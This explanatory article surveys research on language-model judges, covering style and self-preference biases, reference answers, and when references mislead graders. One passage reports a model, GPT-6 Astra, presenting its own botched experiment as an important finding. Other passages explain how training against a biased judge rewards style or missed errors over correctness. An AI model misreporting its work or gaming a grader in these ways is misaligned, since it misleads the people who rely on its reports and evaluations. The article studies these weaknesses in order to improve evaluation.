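The effect of a lenient judge depends on how the team uses the scores. If the judge scores every model two marks too high, the ranking doesn't change, but a rule such as "release anything above 8" will let through too much. Uneven leniency is worse because it can change the ranking. If two models are wrong equally often, but one makes obvious blunders and the other makes believable mistakes, a judge without a reference will tend to rank the second higher. In training, the model isn't penalised for errors the judge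 misses.

### Style bias

An answer's style can affect its score even if its content stays the same. Soumik (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges* with five judges and 50 questions about mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, a model wrote the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, which chat programs display as headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either version or call a tie, which was the right verdict.

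The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. A score of +1 means that the judge always chose markdown, and 0 means no preference. Soumik measured length bias the same way, comparing short answers of about 64 words with versions that a model had padded to about 178 words without adding facts. The last column of the table comes from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

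| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Correct on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Three favoured longer answers, while Claude leaned slightly towards shorter ones. The length results are harder to interpret, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the version meant to be padded was shorter than the original. When Soumik cut detailed answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges correctly chose the more complete version at least 88% of the time. The order of the two answers hardly mattered, although it had a large effect in older studies.

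Perhaps markdown is simply easier to read, in which case the judges would be right to prefer it. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would have the markdown. They chose it 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. (Soumik discarded the answers of another volunteer, who had picked the first response in all 30 pairs.)

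Only two people gave verdicts, and one of them was running the study. With 60 verdicts, the 57% figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and the judges' figures, each based on 30 pairs, are no more precise. The gap between 57% and 97% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 57% and 73% might be chance. The two people also agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. That fits with the layout making little difference to them, and it makes a judge's near-unanimous preference look odd.

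The judges' preference for markdown also varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time in mathematics, but in creative writing Gemini scored only +0.25, Claude scored 0, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Soumik accepts that headings and lists may help readers with technical material. The human sample is too small to divide by subject, so it can't show how much of the preference in mathematics is justified.

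The LLMBar results come closer to showing what happens when the better answer is less attractive on the surface. The judges failed to pick the clearly better answer in a sixth to a third of the pairs. LLMBar's misleading answers are attractive in various ways, so these failures aren't all due to style.

On MT-Bench, a more ordinary set of questions and answers, the judges' verdicts matched human ones 58% to 66% of the time. These rates understate how well the judges did, because people called many more ties. They called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called only 12, so it could have matched at most 79% of the human verdicts.

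Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since then. The five judges also differed so much that their results are weak evidence about any particular newer model. A team can measure the bias of its own judge with a few dozen pairs like Soumik's.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. Zhou and colleagues trace this finding to a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues, and describe later work suggesting that the bias may be part of a wider preference for low-perplexity text, which is text the judge finds easy to predict. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, so it could favour them without recognising them as its own. Answers from a closely related model, or from one trained on the judge's outputs, would benefit too.

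Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. Suppose a judge chooses its own answers over a rival's 70% of the time. If people comparing the same pairs also choose them 70% of the time, the judge has shown no bias. If people choose them only 55% of the time, the 15-point gap may reflect self-preference, though some of it could come from a general preference for markdown, regardless of who wrote the answer.

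In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same 50 questions, with matching instructions about depth and style. The judges had preferences between the two models' answers, but didn't consistently favour their own family. Soumik warns that one model's answers may have been more accurate or complete, so even a clear preference could have been a response to quality rather than family.

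In 2026, Jinming Yang and colleagues measured self-preference in 20 models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that more capable models were no less biased and were sometimes more so. Soumik more cautiously says the study found no strong correlation between self-preference and capability. On either account, a team can't assume that a stronger judge will make its evaluations fairer.

References may reduce self-preference in judges. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) tested for it in judges that had reference answers to free-text questions, and found no significant amount. The paper attributes this to the references making the judgments more objective. This is plausible for questions with a correct answer, since a judge that can check the answer has less need to rely on its own preferences. It's less clear that a reference would have the same effect when the output is a letter or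 an essay.

### Judging open-ended work

Exam questions and short chat answers are fairly easy to judge. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on harder material from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment.

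One failure shows why such work is hard to score without a reference. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A judge that read only the write-up would see a clear claim supported by a number. To mark it down, the judge would have to suspect the set-up and check the limit, which GPT-6 Astra had failed to do in its own experiment.

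Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and none met Epoch's standard either, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tests measured how well the models do the work, so they don't show how well the models would judge it. All the tasks come from one organisation, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

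## Giving a judge model a reference answer

A judge that can't answer a question may still be able to grade answers to it if given the correct one. *No Free Labels* includes a question about Abigail, who leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The task is to find the expense her accounts should show for the year ending 31 December 2023. The correct answer is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the $21,000 total spread evenly over two years. A tempting wrong answer is $3,000, because that's all she has paid by then.

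A reference turns the question into a comparison of two texts, as with the date of the Suez Canal's opening. The judge no longer needs to have learned the accounting rule, but it still has to check that the answer reaches $7,875 by sound steps and recognise the same result in different words, such as "$3,000 paid plus $4,875 owed".

### The judge's own answer as a reference

An early version of this method had the judge write the reference itself. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used GPT-4 to grade answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to an elementary maths problem that it could solve when they asked it separately, apparently because seeing the wrong answer misled it.

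Zheng and colleagues tested two ways to improve GPT-4's grading of maths answers. They used ten questions and showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct 14 times. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, it made this error 6 times, and it often repeated the candidates' mistake in its own solution. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the candidates' answers, and added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference. This reduced the errors to 3.

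GPT-4 wrote both the reference and the verdict, so the reference gave it no new knowledge. It presumably helped that GPT-4 solved the problem before it saw the mistakes in the answers it was judging. With so few verdicts, the difference between 6 and 3 could be due to chance, but the fall from 14 to 3 probably isn't.

Using a judge model's own answer as the reference only works if the judge can solve the problem. MT-Bench comes with GPT-4's reference answers to its 40 maths and reasoning questions. *No Free Labels*, by Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got zero and concluded that there was no triangle.

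### References from financial professionals

To find out how much a correct reference helps, Krumdick and colleagues needed questions with reliable answers. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote and checked 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, which took about an hour per question. The researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions after correcting the references. Six models, ranging from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human marks for correctness. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

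Five of the six models also served as judges. (Gemma 2 2B couldn't keep to the required output format.) Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The paper measures agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of verdicts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

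Because the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Task and question | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, question it got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing between two answers, question it got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
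| Marking one answer, question it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Marking one answer, question it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o was a poor judge on questions it had got wrong itself, unless it had a human-written reference. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help, because that answer was wrong. The other judges also did much better on these questions with human references. Judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and the gap was especially large when they had a reference they had written themselves or no reference.

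A good reference could make up for a weaker judge. When marking single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. The advantage disappeared when the judges chose between two answers, with Qwen scoring 0.85 and GPT-4o 0.86 on F1, another measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Choosing was easier because every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer.

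GPT-4o's references in that comparison were unchecked, and checking them makes a large difference. Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges GPT-4o's answers as references, using only the questions it had answered correctly. Overall kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human references and 0.46 with no reference. They conclude that a model can write the reference as long as a person verifies it.

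The remaining gap between 0.61 and 0.69 may be due to chance, as each figure has a margin of error of 0.06 or 0.07. The grading procedure may also have widened it. The human graders saw the human reference and were told to grade as if it were correct, even if they found an error. A judge given the same reference is more likely to agree with them. This shared reference is unlikely to explain the much larger gains on questions the judges got wrong, because the analysts had checked their references carefully.

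Even with human references, using BLEU to pick the answer with more word overlap gave a kappa of only 0.15. The best reward model scored 0.44 without a reference, and every judge model given a human reference scored higher. BLEU had been much closer to reward models at predicting users' choices on Chatbot Arena, but those choices reflected more than correctness.

### Eleven judges with GPT-4o's references

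The finance questions have correct answers. Shi and colleagues tested references on a wider range of requests, many of which have more than one good answer. They used 1,385 pairs of outputs in which people had chosen the better one:

- 100 ordinary pairs and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, the benchmark with superficially attractive wrong choices
- 200 pairs from MT-Bench
- 411 pairs of summaries written to detailed instructions, from a collection called InstruSum
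- 355 pairs from HREF, a benchmark of tasks such as rewriting text and extracting information

The study left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because people's judgments of them are more subjective. The results therefore provide less evidence about the most open-ended requests.

GPT-4o wrote the references, and eleven less capable models with 7 to 72 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that matched the human choice, averaged over the judges and the five datasets.

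| Prompt | Who wrote the reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's basic prompt | No reference | 72.3% |
| Stronger reference-free prompt | No reference | 73.7% |
| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | The judge | 73.3% |
| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues wrote RefMatch, RefEval and the stronger reference-free prompt. With RefMatch, the judge must choose the output that is more similar to the reference. With RefEval, the judge must decide which output follows the instruction better, checking facts against the reference and considering how closely each output matches it. LLMBar's version inserts the reference under a label attributing it to "a strong AI assistant", without instructions for using it.

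With LLMBar's prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's raised accuracy by 0.7 points, within the margin of error of about 1.5 points. Keeping GPT-4o's reference and switching to RefEval's prompt raised accuracy by 5.1 points. The instructions therefore made much more difference here than the quality of the reference.

The paper highlights a gain of 6.8 points from the basic prompt to RefEval. But some of this comes from RefEval's general advice about facts and length, which the stronger reference-free prompt also contains. RefEval and the stronger prompt are nearly identical apart from the reference and the lines about it, so the 5.4-point difference between them is a better estimate of what the reference adds.

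The gain also depends on the dataset and on the prompt it is compared with. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, accuracy rose from 67.8% with the stronger reference-free prompt to 74.9% with RefEval. On MT-Bench's ordinary chat questions, it rose from 70.9% to 76.7%, but HREF's reference-free prompt did almost as well, at 76.5%.

References also helped when the judges gave each output a mark from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between outputs directly. With the higher mark deciding the winner, a version of RefEval raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. The baseline was the basic prompt, so some of that gain may again come from the general advice.

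### Weak judges gain the most

The average hides large differences between judges. The table shows six of the eleven.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Stronger reference-free prompt | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
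| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

With the basic prompt, Mistral-7B did worse than chance. RefEval raised its accuracy by 22.6 points, but the stronger reference-free prompt alone raised it by 14.2. Llama-3.1-70B, the best judge without a reference, gained almost nothing. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with RefEval than with the stronger reference-free prompt, although the paper's appendix reports a significant improvement for every judge.

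Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge using references it had written itself. RefEval scored 87.6%, compared with 86.8% for their reference-free prompt and 84.6% for RefMatch. RefMatch asks the judge which output looks more like the reference, which may stop a capable judge from using what it could work out for itself. These models are well behind the best of 2026, so the exact figures are dated. The gap in ability between the judge and the writer of the reference probably matters more than how capable either one is.

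Still, the reference doesn't always have to come from a much stronger model. On four of the datasets, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 71.0% without a reference, 73.5% with references from GPT-4o and 73.1% with references from Tulu-2-7B, a model of about the same size. Perhaps a second attempt at the task is useful even when the model that wrote it is no stronger than the judge, as in the MT-Bench maths test. But Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 points with GPT-4o's references and only 0.2 with Tulu's.

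Using more than one reference made little difference to accuracy. One method had the judge compare each pair several times, with a different model's reference each time, and took a majority vote. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.3% with five. Putting three references into a single prompt and asking the judge about similarity to all of them did slightly worse than using one.

References also increased agreement between the judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that a shared reference makes judgments less variable. Judges would agree more if they became more accurate, but also if they all favoured answers that resembled the same reference. The two explanations are hard to separate, although the differences between datasets are suggestive. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points and agreement by only 2.0 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, while on MT-Bench accuracy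 rose by 5.8 points and agreement by 7.1.

### A case study with human-edited references

If GPT-4o's references help weaker judges, human references might help GPT-4o. To test this, Shi and colleagues randomly chose 23 pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly using its own references, out of the 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar. One of the researchers revised the references for those 23 pairs, seeing only the instruction and GPT-4o's draft so that the edits couldn't favour either output.

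| Judge | No reference | RefEval, GPT-4o's references | RefEval, with the edited references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

All four judges improved, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o's gain of 1.6 points is about five pairs. It had misjudged all 23 pairs whose references were edited, so the edits could only raise its score or leave it the same. A fair test would also have edited references for pairs that GPT-4o had judged correctly, where a change could have lowered its score. The paper is also inconsistent, as its full results list GPT-4o at 88.9% on these adversarial pairs with unedited references, slightly more than the 88.4% it scored after the editing.

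The finance questions in *No Free Labels* provide better evidence that human references can help a strong judge. People checked every reference for these questions, and GPT-4o improved as a judge even on the ones it could already answer.

### What the prompts tell the judge to reward

Shi and colleagues describe the judge in RefMatch as a "semantic and stylistic matcher". They instruct it to first identify which parts of the reference are essential for the request, and not to count shared words or formatting if an output fails to do what the user asked. But the judge must still choose the output that is more similar to the reference.

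With RefEval, a judge model picks the better output, but two of RefEval's instructions also favour outputs that resemble the reference. They direct the judge to consider how closely each output matches the reference, and discourage extraneous content that goes beyond it. A third instruction favours brief answers, which may count against resemblance if the reference is long.

For the letter to Sam about his dog, RefEval's advice on brevity favours the three-sentence letter, while its advice on matching favours a longer one with the same pleasantries as the 180-word reference. Suppose a third letter adds the writer's phone number so that Sam can get in touch. This might be the most useful sentence in any of the letters, but a judge that follows RefEval closely may count it as a fault because it isn't in the reference.

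Instructions like these can still raise accuracy on a fixed set of outputs. GPT-4o's references were usually good, and the models that wrote the outputs hadn't been trained to imitate them. An output that resembled the reference was therefore more likely to be correct and to follow the instruction. A weak judge that can't assess quality directly can use resemblance as evidence of it.

As a simplified example, suppose a judge gives one point for each fact it believes is correct and half a point for each feature of the reference's style. One answer has six correct facts and three of the style features. Another has four correct facts, two believable errors and two of the features. A weak judge misses both errors and counts six facts in each answer, so the style points decide the result. The better answer wins by 7.5 to 7, and the judge's accuracy has gone up because it rewards style.

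If someone uses this judge to train a model, the model's outputs change during training. The model might produce two answers with the same six correct facts, one with three style features and one with five. They score 7.5 and 8.5, so training favours the second, although its content is no better. An answer with only five correct facts but six style features would score 8, also higher than the first. This problem would not show up in the judge's accuracy on the original test.

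There is some evidence that the judges mostly compared content. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse output often has a more engaging tone or better formatting. GPT-4o's references were probably polished too, so a judge that matched surface style would have tended to choose the worse outputs. Yet RefMatch scored 74.1% on these pairs, compared with 67.8% for the stronger reference-free prompt. The judges must have paid considerable attention to whether the outputs followed the instruction.

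But in each of these pairs, one output follows the instruction and the other doesn't. RefMatch's warning about surface similarity applies only to outputs that fail the instruction. As a model improves, more of its outputs will follow the instruction, and the judge will have to choose between them on other grounds, including style. None of the five datasets consists of pairs like Soumik's, with the same content in two styles, so these results can't measure a preference for the reference's style.

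The prompts in *No Free Labels* give the judge less reason to reward resemblance to the reference. They tell it to compare the answer with the reference but to consider only correctness, and for single answers they allow only two verdicts, correct or incorrect. Two correct answers should therefore get the same verdict even if one sounds more like the reference. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test whether the judges ignored style. Prompts like these also need questions with a correct answer, so they would be little help in choosing between two polite letters to Sam.

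## When a reference helps a judge and when it misleads one

The finance questions in *No Free Labels* each have one right answer, and a correct reference made the judges much better at grading them. But a news article has many acceptable summaries. To measure how much this matters, Kumar and colleagues kept the judge and the outputs the same and changed only what the judge could read alongside them.

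### News summaries

The outputs came from FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as factually right or wrong. The reference was a summary of the same article written by a person. The judge, an inexpensive Google model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 summaries, which contained 320 wrong sentences and 312 correct ones.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. A judge that flags every sentence, or none, scores 0.5.

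| What the judge saw with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Given only the summary, the judge flagged almost everything, so catching 93% of the errors isn't impressive. Adding the article made it far more selective. Adding only the reference didn't help, and the small drop from 0.565 to 0.552 may be due to chance.

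The last row is surprising because adding a correct reference more than doubled the judge's false alarms, even though the judge still had the article, which contained everything it needed. With neither text, 54% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The article raised this to 74%, and adding the reference lowered it to 58%, which cancelled about four-fifths of the gain.

Kumar and colleagues think the judge treats whatever is missing from the reference as unsupported. Suppose an article reports that a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal, blocked it for six days and delayed hundreds of other ships, but the reference mentions only the six-day blockage. If a model's summary correctly adds that the accident delayed hundreds of ships, a judge that looks for this in the reference won't find it.

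That explains the errors with the reference alone, but it's less obvious why a judge that also has the article would make them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge compares the two short summaries because that is easier than searching a long article for the right passage. They present this as an interpretation because they measured only the judge's complaints, not how it arrived at them.

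Another of their tests, on a collection of answers based on retrieved passages, fits the explanation. When they gave the judge passages from a different question, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The right passages reduced them to 7.5. A judge seems to complain more about an output when given text that doesn't support it, even if the text has nothing to do with the question.

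The summary result is unlikely to be a fluke. In two more runs, the judge scored 0.551 and 0.555 with the reference alone, and 0.619 and 0.627 with both texts. But all the runs used the same judge and the same collection of summaries. A small model also matched each complaint to a sentence, and no person checked its work. When a different model redid some of the matching, it credited fewer complaints, but the drop was about the same with and without the article. The differences between the rows are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

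FRANK's labels also cover only errors within sentences, so they don't record whether a summary left out the article's main point. A reference might help a judge notice that omission.

The prompt may also have contributed to the harm. Only its block of material changed between runs, and no run warned the judge that the reference was just one of many acceptable summaries. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, instructions for using a reference mattered more than who had written it, so a warning might have prevented some of the false alarms. Their judges also had an easier task because they chose between two outputs, and a fact that is missing from the reference but present in both outputs gives neither an advantage.

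### Questions with one right answer

Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on 500 questions from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs each correct answer with a plausible invented one. The source was a short passage of background knowledge, and the reference was the correct answer.

| What the judge saw with the question and answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
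|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| Source passage | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
| Reference | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

Here the reference did better than the source. Adding it to the source also helped, raising balanced accuracy from 0.852 to about 0.90.

Part of this gain arises because the correct answers in the test repeat the reference, so the judge only has to match two texts. About three-quarters of the reference's advantage over the source came from correct answers that the judge no longer flagged. The wrong answers are a fairer test, and on those the reference was ahead by only three points, 88% to 85%. Real answers are usually longer than the reference and phrased differently, which would make correct ones harder to recognise.

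Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers. This is the most plausible reading, but the two tests also differ in other ways, such as the length of the texts and whether the judge had to find errors or give a single verdict. The question-answering test was exploratory, but two repeats gave almost the same results.

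On HaluEval, hiding the question from a judge that had neither source nor reference improved its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790. It wrongly flagged only 20% of the correct answers, compared with 54% when it could see the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and then mark down anything that differed from it. If so, a judge given no reference may still be using one it made up. The prompts for the two versions weren't identical, though, so the wording may have contributed.

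### Judges that trust their own answer over the reference

A judge can also stick to its own answer when the prompt contains a different one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using thirteen judges and factual questions from four datasets. They replaced each correct reference with a false one, and had a model write a one-sentence answer matching the correct reference and another matching the false one. The judge had to say whether an answer was correct according to the reference in the prompt, so with a false reference it should accept the false answer and reject the true one.

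They made the false references mainly by replacing the correct answer with either a random one or a plausible one. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and a plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly. Guessing would score 50%.

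| Judge | True reference, then random false one | True reference, then plausible false one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The judges most often erred by rejecting an answer that plainly matched the false reference. In one example, the reference and the answer both named the racing driver Lando Norris, but the judge marked the answer incorrect.

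Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges' own knowledge caused the drop in accuracy by taking questions that a judge had answered wrongly and using its wrong answer as the false reference. The drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answers. The drop was larger when the false reference named someone famous, perhaps because the judges had learned more that contradicted it.

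Asking the judges to reason first, showing them examples and giving more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. Larger models weren't reliably better either. But models trained to reason at length may have largely overcome it, at least for short factual answers. In Lee and colleagues' results, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost much less than the ordinary one. These results suggest that Lee and colleagues are wrong to call the problem a fundamental limitation of judge models.

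The random replacements also exaggerate the danger, because few real answer keys contain errors as implausible as calling Joyce John II a great goalkeeper. The plausible replacements are closer to what a team might encounter, and GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points with them.

The problem is most serious when the reference is right and the judge is out of date. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, describe such a case in South Korean fire-safety law. A 2022 reform split the national code in two, and models such as GPT-4o often still cite the old standards. A judge with the same outdated knowledge might reject an answer based on the current code, even if the judge's prompt includes the current rule.

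### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

Even a judge that follows the reference faithfully will make mistakes if the reference is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 624 short factual answers. The judge, which saw a list of reference answers, wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, most of which should have been on the list.

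A later test used new answers from EVOUNA, a public collection with its own reference-based labels. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct are factually wrong. Some references were out of date.

Chae and colleagues found the same imbalance with longer answers. They used questions that members of the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human graders in 88.3% of cases. It rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%.

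Many of the wrongly rejected answers were more specific than a short official reply. The phone number in the letter to Sam raised the same problem. The judge had to decide whether the answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough relative to the official one, but the grading prompt had no instructions on how to treat extra detail.

In both studies, the judge was wrongly strict about twelve or thirteen times as often as it was wrongly lenient. Judges without references tend to be too lenient, as Kranti and Vajjala found. A reference can therefore change the direction of a judge's errors as well as their number. Wrongly strict verdicts may be the less harmful mistake for a team deciding which medical answers to release, but they could lead a team collecting varied answers for training to discard the unusual ones it wanted.

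Labelling errors that go in one direction don't average out, and they can affect decisions that rely on the labels. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues used reference labels to choose how a system should estimate its confidence in its answers. The labels came from exact matching, which had rejected 42% of the correct answers in the test set. When the system withheld every answer below 80% confidence, it gave 57 fewer correct answers per 100 with the chosen estimates than with its original ones, and withheld only 8 more wrong answers per 100. The effect was much smaller on new questions, where it may have been due to chance.

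Feng and colleagues propose trusting a match with the reference and checking the facts when an answer doesn't match. Their grader, FactForm, searches Wikipedia using only the question, so the answer it is grading can't influence the evidence. A judge then fills in a short form and a program calculates the score. On the new answers, FactForm withheld about 8% of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 20% for the judge that had only the references. But it gave wrong answers 7% of full credit instead of 3% and cost about four times as much.

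The extra checking is less useful when references are complete and up to date. On the pilot answers, the simpler judge had a lower average error than FactForm (0.046 vs. 0.069). FactForm's overall result also comes from short questions about facts that Wikipedia covers well, so the approach may not work for specialist or local knowledge.

### References that are wrong

Lee and colleagues' false references also show how an ordinary mistake in an answer key can affect scores. GPT-5 judged answers according to the false reference 95% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and type of replacement. This is useful if a team's references are right, but it also means that almost every mistake in the key will affect the scores. GPT-4o ignored more of the false references, and would presumably also ignore more of the correct ones that it disagreed with.

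Suppose a team has 200 questions and ten of the references are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 190. Another model that makes the same ten mistakes as the references, and no others, scores 200. This could easily happen if a related model wrote the references.

A judge that writes its own reference can cause this problem itself, as GPT-4o did in *No Free Labels*. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same weakness, but answering the question first made judges much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right. The paper recommends answering first mainly for subjects in which the judge is usually right.

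Changing how much the judge relies on the reference can't fix both kinds of error. The judge will repeat the reference's mistakes if it's told to rely more on the reference, and will reject facts missing from its training data if it's told to rely more on what it learned in training. When the reference conflicts with what the judge learned, settling the question takes separate evidence, such as a dated source, or a person's review.

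### Scores and rankings

Teams often care less about the exact score than about which model ranks first. Some of the errors above would lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing their ranking.

In *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared reference-based and reference-free metrics on eight datasets covering a range of tasks. The reference-free metrics correlated better with human ratings and were more sensitive to poor language. But their performance varied with the task and the quality of the texts, so the researchers advised testing them before using them on unusual inputs or tasks with very varied answers. Good references are often hardest to write for those same tasks, so a team can't avoid the problem by switching to reference-based metrics. The study also predates the judges that teams now use.

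*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test on tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to another program, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the tool calls of three models, with and without the correct call in the prompt as a reference. All three models scored higher without the reference, but their ranking stayed broadly the same, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live first.

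Laskar and colleagues suggest that the judges were too strict when they had the reference, penalising calls that differed slightly from the correct one but would still have worked. But the judges may have been too lenient without it. The human part of the study doesn't settle this, because it compared the two judges with each other, not the two ways of grading.

A stable order among three models is only modest evidence, particularly when one is far ahead. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live averaged 70.4% on the programmatic score for spoken requests, and the other two averaged 60.4% and 59.2%. Almost any reasonable method would have ranked it first. When judging, Gemini-2.5-Pro also tended to give Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live higher scores than GPT-5 did. A team comparing two versions of the same model, perhaps one point apart, can't assume that a reference-free judge will rank them correctly.

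### Choosing a method for four tasks

An arithmetic problem usually has one correct value, although it can be written in several ways. A program that treats "0.5" and "1/2" as equal can compare the answer with a checked key, so no judge is needed. A judge may even be worse. When Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check worked solutions in a revision loop, only about a fifth of its complaints were accurate. But a program that only compares answers can't check whether the working is sound. If that matters, as it did in the question about leased telephones, a judge with a reference solution is a better choice.

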